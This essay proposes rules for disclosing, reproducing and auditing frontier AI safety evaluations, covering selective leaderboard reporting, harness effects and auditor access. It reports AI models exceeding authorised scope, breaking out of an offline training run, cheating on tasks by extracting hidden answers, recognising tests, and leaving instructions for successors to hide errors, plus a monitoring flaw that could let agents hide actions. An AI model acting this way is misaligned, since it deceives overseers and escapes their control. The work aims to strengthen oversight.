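No regulator holds a similar file on AI evaluations, but one popular leaderboard has given outsiders a partial view. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and identified models that companies were testing under disguised names. Meta had 27 of them shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

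The researchers could not see the private scores, so they measured the effect with their own models. They entered the same model twice under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way, so a company with two identical entries can gain several places by chance if it publishes only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

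How much a company gains from 27 versions is less certain. The paper's simulated gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show their own model to users less often than its rivals. The experiment with the two copies is still convincing because anyone allowed to enter a model twice could repeat it.

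Private entries also give a company more questions from the public to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's final training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Developers often need to choose among several candidate models, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses. They propose a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately at once, for example three, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The Arena measures what people like, not safety, but any developer could likewise test many versions of a model for safety and report on only one.

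### What developers publish now

Outsiders have no such sample of hidden runs for the safety tests in system cards, so they can only examine what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The 2025 index covered a different set of companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several indicators. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

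Most of the companies publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks. Wan and colleagues found that these evaluations include little about methods and often lack the detail an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions may recall the answers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

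Developers sometimes publish their reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a 17-page card available by July, with eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Google had said it would publish a detailed technical report only once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Under that policy, people can use a model for months before they can read the full report on it.

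Some reports are missing entirely. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents that identified only four with a system card of their own. The index's lead author, Leon Staufer, points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning as well as on the underlying model, so a card for the model is a poor substitute. A legal duty does not close such gaps immediately. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked for the training data summaries that EU law requires and found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

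### A full disclosure rule

A rule against selective reporting has to fix the choices before the scores exist. One version, with an invented deadline, would work as follows.

1. Before the tests for a release begin, the member files a plan with the standards body, which dates and publishes it. The plan names each test, the number of runs, the way the member will combine them into one score, and the score that counts as failure.
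2. The member publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that a program calculates from the file of parameters and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the released version has a different fingerprint from the tested one, the member explains what changed.
3. The member logs every run, including those that crashed or that staff stopped early.
4. The report covers every test in the plan, with the number of runs, the average and the spread. If a test did not take place, its line stays in the report with the reason.
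5. Beside each score the report gives the failure threshold and lists the safeguards that staff had switched off.
6. The report lists every departure from the plan, with its date and reason, and gives the result under the original plan as well.
7. The member publishes on the day of release or, if it does not release the model, within 90 days of the last test.

A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why the fifth step matters. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs. The institute said OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use. Without that fact, a reader might assume the rate applies to the product customers buy. The article also reports a rate of zero percent for the older GPT-5.5, but from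 a smaller set of tests, so that comparison also needs the number of runs.

Developers test their models constantly, and no rule could make them register every informal trial. Registration still helps, because a lucky score in a private trial does not raise the score on the next test. Suppose a developer privately tests the ten versions in the earlier example, picks the one that scored 87.7 percent, and only then files a plan and tests it again. The new score will average 82.8 percent, the version's true rate. This works only if the developer did not also use the private tests to train the model to pass, so the plan should state any overlap between the training data and the test.

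Anyone can compare the plan with the report and see what is missing, but an auditor would need the member's computing logs to find secret repetitions of the official test. The plan should also include the harness, since it can change a score substantially.

### How the rule compares with reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and co-authors, proposes STREAM, the best-developed reporting standard for such tests. It covers evaluations of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, with 28 criteria in six categories and worked examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can judge system cards against it. Some developers already share many details with government institutes, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which applies STREAM to three system cards from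 spring 2025, argues that public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

STREAM improves how a report describes its tests, while the rule above determines which tests it must include. A standards body should require both. Otherwise, a developer could describe one flattering test to the highest standard and leave out nine others, or register and report all ten too vaguely for anyone to judge them. The body would also need something like STREAM for hacking and other risks.

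The Transparency Index overlaps with the rule in having indicators for risk thresholds, a log of changes to the model, and whether risk results are published at the same time as the model. None of its short definitions requires reporting the number of runs or filing a plan in advance.

### Results that would help an attacker

Full disclosure can be dangerous. If a report includes the prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards, anyone can use them until the developer fixes the flaw. An attacker could learn from the detailed results of a biological weapons test which steps the model can help with.

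The result alone is much less useful to an attacker than the details of the test. A member could always publish the name of the test, the date, the number of runs, the threshold and whether the model passed, and give the details only to an auditor or a government institute. If it also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full confidential report, it can't change the report later without someone noticing. The registered plan can likewise include a fingerprint of any secret test questions. If the developer can repair a flaw, it could publish the details after the repair or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first.

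Somebody other than the member has to decide which results are too dangerous to publish. The Paris Call's signatories promised to publish their "non-sensitive" findings, and a company that decides which of its own results are sensitive will be tempted to include the embarrassing ones. An auditor could confirm each withheld result, and the report should state how many there are. Open-weight models remain a problem because nobody can recall the copies if a serious flaw turns up after release.

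### Models that fail and never come out

System cards normally accompany releases, so a model shelved for failing its tests may leave no public record. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

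OpenAI deserves some credit, because without the announcement outsiders might never have heard of the failure. But the two tests are unnamed, so other developers, who may well have the same problem, can't run them on their own models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, and any company that trains agents for long tasks would want to know how strong the trade-off is. The public can't tell how far below the bar the model fell, or whether earlier models that OpenAI released had cleared it.

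The evidence from medicine has the same gap. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's approval files, which exist only for drugs the agency approved, so their figures exclude drugs that companies abandoned.

The remedy is to tie the duty to publish to testing rather than release. The report on a shelved model could be short: the tests, the scores beside those of its predecessor, the thresholds and the decision. Developers discard many versions for mundane reasons, so the duty should cover only the main ones. It would be safer to start the duty at an event that is harder to avoid, such as the end of training for any model above a set size, than when the member files its plan. Otherwise, a company that saw bad signs in private could avoid publishing by never filing.

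### Failures in real use

Some failures happen outside any test. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government in September. Rai describes the model involved as experimental, so a rule limited to released products would not have covered the incident.

The gap of about three months could reflect a failure of monitoring, if OpenAI did not notice the incident for most of the summer, or a failure of disclosure, if it knew early and waited. An incident report should therefore give four dates: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it, when it told those affected, and when it told the public. OpenAI has shown that it can supply such a timeline. On 25 September it disclosed that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had reached a public chatbot five days earlier. According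 to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

The people affected need to know first, so a standard could give members a few days from discovery to notify the owner of a system that their model has entered, and a few weeks to publish an account. If the flaw the model used hasn't been fixed by then, the public account can leave out the method. The deadlines have to run from discovery because members can't report what they haven't noticed, but this gives members with poor monitoring more time. The standard therefore needs a separate monitoring requirement, such as the break-out tests in the previous section.

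Incident counts need to be interpreted as carefully as test scores. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that one public database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More people used AI in 2025 and more of them were looking for problems, so the figures do not show that the systems became less safe. A member that reports ten incidents may be more careless or more honest than one that reports two. Readers can compare the two only if both have the same duty to look for incidents and report them.

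### Would developers test less?

If a company must publish bad results, it can protect itself by not looking for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $200,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw. Finding the flaw early saves the company $2 million, so the test is worth $400,000 on average and the company runs it. If the company must also publish the flaw, and the bad press costs it $2 million, the expected cost of the test rises to $600,000. That is more than the test is worth, so the company skips it and nobody learns about the flaw. Skipping the test may also make the company safer in court, since it can say it didn't know.

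A minimum test list answers much of this objection. If every member must run the listed tests, a missing result is a breach that readers can see in the report. Drug companies could not avoid disclosure to the FDA by skipping trials, because they needed the trials to win approval. A list also means that a failed test harms a company less, because its rivals must publish their failures too. In September 2026, by contrast, the headlines were only about OpenAI's shelved model.

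The list does not help with tests that aren't on it, including open-ended searches for unknown dangers, which a company can easily cut back without anyone noticing. These searches should have a different disclosure rule. A member could publish the number of days its staff spent searching and any serious danger they found, and give the rest of their notes only to the auditor. Treating members leniently when they report their own problems would also make them less reluctant to search. US law similarly requires drug trials to be registered and reported only from the second phase of testing onward. Some of what companies learn in the earliest trials stays private, but the loss is smaller than if they stopped running those trials.

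## Reproducing a developer's test results from outside

Even if a member publishes every run under a plan filed in advance, its figures may be wrong, because its own staff set up the test, graded the answers and wrote the report. Outsiders can check a published score by recomputing it from the developer's logs, rerunning the same test on the same model, or testing the same claim with a new test.

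Recomputing the scores exposes arithmetic mistakes and generous grading, but it doesn't show whether the model would give the same answers again. Rerunning the test exposes lucky scores, invented scores and undisclosed settings, but a rerun of a badly made test gives the same misleading result. A new test can show whether the claim holds outside the test the developer picked. If its result differs from the developer's, the reason is harder to identify because so much has changed at once.

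| What the outsider needs | To recompute | To rerun | For a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts (all that the model read, wrote and did) | All of them | To trace a disagreement | For comparison |
| Scoring rule | Yes | Yes | The developer's definition of success |
| Fixed model version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and tasks | Those in the transcripts | Yes | No |
| Harness | No | Identical | At least as capable |
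| Budget for each task | No | Identical | At least as large |
| Safeguard settings | To interpret the score | Identical | Identical |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with EU law. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results when a test is rerun with the same data, code and conditions. But a developer can demonstrate reproducibility by giving its code and data to the AI Office, the EU body that receives developers' reports, or by using public interfaces and tools. The developer could therefore satisfy the definition without anyone having rerun the test.

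### Recomputing a score from the logs

Two people can score the same transcripts very differently. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

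METR normally counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

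A standard should therefore set the rule for scoring cheating before the test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is a pass, so counting cheating as failure makes it easier for a model to pass. Yet a model that breaks into the answer file may be more dangerous than its score indicates. The safest course is to publish the score under each rule, as METR did.

Recomputing also requires enough transcripts. Under the Code, developers are to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five are enough to see what a test looks like but too few to check the grading. If a developer had misgraded one transcript in ten, five random samples would include a misgraded one only 41 percent of the time. The AI Office would need 29 samples to raise this to 95 percent, so it should probably ask for more than five.

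### Rerunning a test on another harness

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7 percent on one harness and 99.9 percent on another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

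The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, an outsider who didn't know the reasoning setting could miss the published score by 45 points. On the Provider Adapter, the same mistake would lower the score by about three points. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

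OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that removing both limits raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use. It has an obvious interest in that advice, but the official harness did delete the model's plans.

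ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. It now reports both scores, with labels, but readers can easily overlook the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, still far above Sol's score.

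I would want a safety standard to use the stronger harness in any test of dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will not choose the weaker one. The Code likewise tells developers to match both the skill of likely misusers and the tools the model will have in use. A common harness is still useful for comparing members.

Safeguard settings matter as much. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0 percent of cases. It is unclear from this wording whether Astra had its safeguards on, and nobody could rerun the test properly without knowing.

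### Testing the same claim with a new test

SWE-bench Pro gives a model real programming problems and runs hidden tests on its solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also adopted it and tests every model with the same setup (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Using the same setup is a sound way to rerun a test, but it would not have revealed what was wrong with SWE-bench Pro itself.

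OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its July audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4 percent of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI put the share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged.

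Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions for lacking details that were not in the instructions. Others left out requirements, misled the model about the correct behaviour, or had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. These faults both lower and raise scores. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, which would have been impossible if the broken 30 percent had all been unsolvable. Some of the passes may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

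Even a hundred careful reruns would only have confirmed the 80.3 percent result. Someone had to read the tasks or write new ones to find out whether the result meant anything.

In a second example, Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, but it did in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack test, described earlier. Both results can be correct, but the Institute's result contradicts the broad claim that Astra stays within its limits.

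### Deciding whether two results agree

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a dangerous task in 3 of 10 runs, and an outsider gets 6 of 10. Doubling the rate looks like a failed reproduction.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if the true rates were equal. Of the 20 runs, 9 succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9. In 105,840 of these, one side gets four successes and the other five. In the remaining 62,120, the split is 3 to 6 or more uneven, so the two-sided *p* value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37.

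It would be a mistake to conclude that the outsider has reproduced the result. The data fit a true difference of anything from about 12 points in the developer's disfavour to about 60 points the other way, taking the developer's rate as too high in the first case and too low in the second. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, ten runs on each side would produce a significant difference only about one time in eight. To detect that difference 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, the usual formula gives

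*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

runs on each side, and Fisher's test, which is stricter, needs closer to 50. If a standard treated "no significant difference" as success, members would learn to run each test as few times as possible.

The standard needs a tolerance band, written down before anyone sees the scores, and a minimum number of runs. Let the model's true success rate be *p*, and let the developer and the outsider run the test *n*₁ and *n*₂ times. If both use the same setup, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)), and about 95 percent of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Nobody knows *p* in advance, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than one quarter, so the band is never wider than

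*b* = 0.98√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

| Runs on each side | Widest band | True gap that the check catches 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±44 points | 63 points |
| 42 | ±21 points | 31 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 800 | ±5 points | 7 points |

A standards body that can tolerate a difference of 10 points therefore has to require about 200 runs each from the developer and the outsider. If the developer ran the test only ten times, the band would still be 31 points even if the outsider ran it a thousand times.

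The widest band is too loose for rates near zero, which many safety results are. If a developer reports that its model gave harmful help in 2 percent of 200 runs and an outsider finds 8 percent, the six-point gap falls within the ten-point band. The standard should instead use the two sides' combined rate, here 5 percent, for *p*. The band then shrinks to 4.3 points, and the developer's figure fails the check.

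With illustrative numbers, the clause could read as follows. *Each side completes at least 200 runs with the registered harness. The result is reproduced if the two rates differ by no more than the band, calculated from their combined rate. If they differ by more, both sides repeat the test once, and a second difference outside the band means that the result is not reproduced. If either side completes fewer than 200 runs, the check is inconclusive.*

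Repeating a test whose result falls outside the band protects honest members. In 20 tests with a 95 percent band, a member that reported everything correctly would have a 64 percent chance of falling outside at least once. If a miss counts only when the repeat also misses, the chance drops to about 5 percent.

Two scores can also agree without settling whether the model passed. Suppose a model must refuse at least 85 percent of harmful requests, and the developer measures 86 percent and the outsider 80, each over 200 runs. The six-point gap is within the margin of about seven points, so the scores agree, but only the developer's is a pass. It would be fair to use the combined rate of 83 percent if the developer reported every run. If outsiders can't confirm that, the decision should be based on their own score.

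These formulas assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some tasks are easier than others. When both sides run the same list of tasks equally often, their scores vary less than the formulas assume, so the band is wider than necessary. More complicated measures need their own bands. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. An outsider who measured 300 minutes would have little reason to call METR's estimate wrong.

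### Secret questions

Outsiders need a test's questions to rerun it, but developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The usual remedy is for a trusted holder to keep the questions secret and run every model itself. ARC Prize does this with a set of hidden games, and its testing code is public, so outsiders can inspect everything else. The public games are a poor substitute for the hidden ones. One team in ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores (ARC Prize, 2026).

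To test a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, a trusted holder has to send its secret questions to the developer, which could then train on them. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to train without permission on the questions independent evaluators send after a model's release, or on the answers. Secrecy also prevents anyone else from spotting bad questions. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public, but a secret test needs a second organisation that is allowed to read the questions.

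### Hosted models that change or disappear

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports on an attempt to recheck a study of hosted models. The researchers took their measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models they had originally named were no longer available. The researchers could no longer reproduce with certainty an unexplained failure in the original study, but they still had the output of every run. They recommend treating such outputs as the primary record.

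A model can also change under the same name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that the errors of hosted GPT models on a materials-science task varied over time, by 9 percent for GPT-4 and 19 percent for GPT-3.5. Part of that variation may be chance rather than a change to the models, and an outsider usually can't tell the difference.

The remedy of archiving old versions exists only in part. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the trained parameters of every model it releases, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. *On model weight preservation*, by Haggstrom, quotes the promise. But preservation does not give outsiders access. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires, and says only that it hopes to make past models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired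 in January 2026, is an exception, since paying users can still reach it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

A standard could require members to keep each released version of a model in working order for, say, three years and to run it for an auditor on request. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that repeating a study also takes the prompts, the settings and the required output format. The archive should include these and the safeguards along with the model's parameters.

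*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes automated monitoring of the behavior of hosted models still in service, so that an audit conclusion lapses when the system changes. An evaluator could send the same few hundred questions every week and apply the tolerance band to the answers. This would catch large changes but could easily miss small ones.

### Dangerous tests

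If a test is too dangerous to publish, a second qualified team can still rerun it in a secure facility, where the questions and transcripts stay on site. The EU Code's options for giving evaluators access include working on the developer's premises and on hardware the developer supplies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

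This lets a second team reproduce the results without opening the process to the public. Outsiders would have to trust two teams instead of one, which is an improvement only if the second team is free to announce a different result.

### Terms of service that forbid testing

Safety testing often involves asking a model for things that the developer's terms of service prohibit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms ruled out independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They proposed a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical safe harbour, which protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both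 because, even if a company promises not to sue, they cannot test its model once their accounts are suspended.

Progress since then has been patchy. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. The US Justice Department had already said it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, as CyberScoop notes, but that policy does not stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account.

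In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects firms with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if third parties take action against them. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, and the promise covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

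The EU Code goes further for a smaller group. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test released models, provided the evaluators don't, for example, disrupt the service or misuse personal data. A company may normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. But the companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so researchers who aren't selected can't count on the protection. A standards body could protect these researchers too by requiring its members to offer both safe harbours to anyone who follows its testing rules.

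### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will also pass every exact repeat of that test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which makes this a real concern, although a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

The general remedy is to vary the tests and make them resemble ordinary work, then compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use. If a model behaves worse in the more realistic tests, a standard should require members to report the gap. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, as METR did, though this works only while the reasoning is honest. METR warns that if future models show fewer obvious faults, they may have become better at hiding them, and that ruling this out takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. This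 is the least developed of the remedies here.

### Where open-weight models help

Several of these obstacles are smaller when anyone can download the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that a user with enough computing power can run a known version of an open-weight model. The developer can't withdraw or change that copy, and an outsider can check whether its fingerprint matches the one in the developer's report. The tester also doesn't depend on an account that could be suspended, and can keep secret test questions on their own machines.

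Even when outsiders can download a model, rerunning tests on a large one requires expensive hardware. A company that also offers the model as a hosted product may add filters that the download lacks, in which case a rerun on the download checks the model but not the product.

Open-weight models can also help outsiders check closed ones. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of closed models include at least one open model, so that part of the work remains repeatable. A standard could also use an open model to calibrate test harnesses. The developer and the outsider would each test the same agreed open-weight model alongside the developer's closed one. If their scores for the open model differ, their harnesses differ, and they should fix that first. If their scores match for the open model but not for the closed one, the developer most likely changed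 the closed model or its settings, or published a wrong score.

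## What auditors may see and what they may publish

Outsiders can rerun tests on a released model, but they can't test versions that never left the company or find out whether its staff read the alerts. Auditors need access to the company to check these things, and at present the company decides who gets access, what they see and how much they may publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have less power than the companies because there are no uniform rules.

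An audit can be no better than its access, because an auditor can't find a flaw in something it never sees. The finding then has to reach the public. Suppose that an auditor has a chance *a* of finding a serious flaw if one exists, and that the company secretly removes a share *r* of such findings from the public report. The public then learns of a flaw with probability *d* = *a*(1 − *r*). If the chance of a flaw was *q* before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that a company with a clean report has a flaw anyway is

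*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that half of all companies have a serious flaw.

| Access | Chance that the auditor finds the flaw | Share of findings secretly removed | Chance of a flaw despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20% | None | 44% |
| Deep | 80% | None | 17% |
| Deep | 80% | Half | 38% |
| Deep | 80% | All | 50% |

An access contract has to specify both what the auditor may see and what it may publish. If the company can drop half of the findings without disclosing it, deep access leaves readers almost as uncertain as shallow access does, and if it can drop all of them, a clean report is worthless as evidence.

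Even auditors with full access may still reach the wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors with very different access can produce reports that look alike. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

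| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
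| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible; leading companies should begin pilots |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | As AAL-3, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those of AAL-3 |

"Frontier AI" here includes any system no more than a year behind the best, so AAL-1 would apply to many companies and AAL-2 to a few. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice in January 2026. Most outside assessments fell below it because they used only public information and public products. Such assessments rarely establish the exact conditions of a company's test, whether the result holds more widely, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that did open their records usually did so under one-off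 contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. An auditor who tests one model and draws a conclusion about the whole company makes what the paper calls an abstraction error. To avoid this, auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of governance and computing power allocation, with more access for higher levels. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

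Time also limits an audit. Outside reviewers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days. In a few days they can run tests they already have, but they need weeks to design new tests for a specific model, fix the faults in those tests and run them again. A company-wide audit takes even longer, and its conclusions go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with an extra review after a major release or a serious incident.

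AAL-4 is hard to reach because the auditor has to know that nothing is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 training records and that 20 of them show a model tampering with its monitor. An auditor who draws 150 at random has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the company removes the 20 first, the chance is zero, even if the auditor reads all 980 that remain. Computing records could help the auditor detect the removal, because every training run uses chips, and the company would have to explain any run that appears in the computing records but not in the training records it provides.

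Some of the paper's many authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for developers, so they are recommending a service that their employers supply. That is a reason to scrutinize how much auditing they propose, but it doesn't affect the point about the missing records.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, argued in September 2026 that outside evaluators start testing too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint (the last copy of a model saved during training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is insufficient.

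Some of the most serious dangers arise while only the company's own staff use the model. A model that works against its makers could start running copies of itself without permission, or sabotage the training of its successor, months before anyone outside can test it. Apollo points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

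Risk also depends on what surrounds the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs and how staff respond to alarms. In a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in the company's monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. No test of the model would have revealed this flaw.

Apollo's remaining reason is that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that, to deal with this, evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning they can see the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

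Training records can settle questions that tests can't. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. Only the training data and evaluation logs would show whether the developer had trained the model to do well on that test. The article also reports OpenAI's own published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users.

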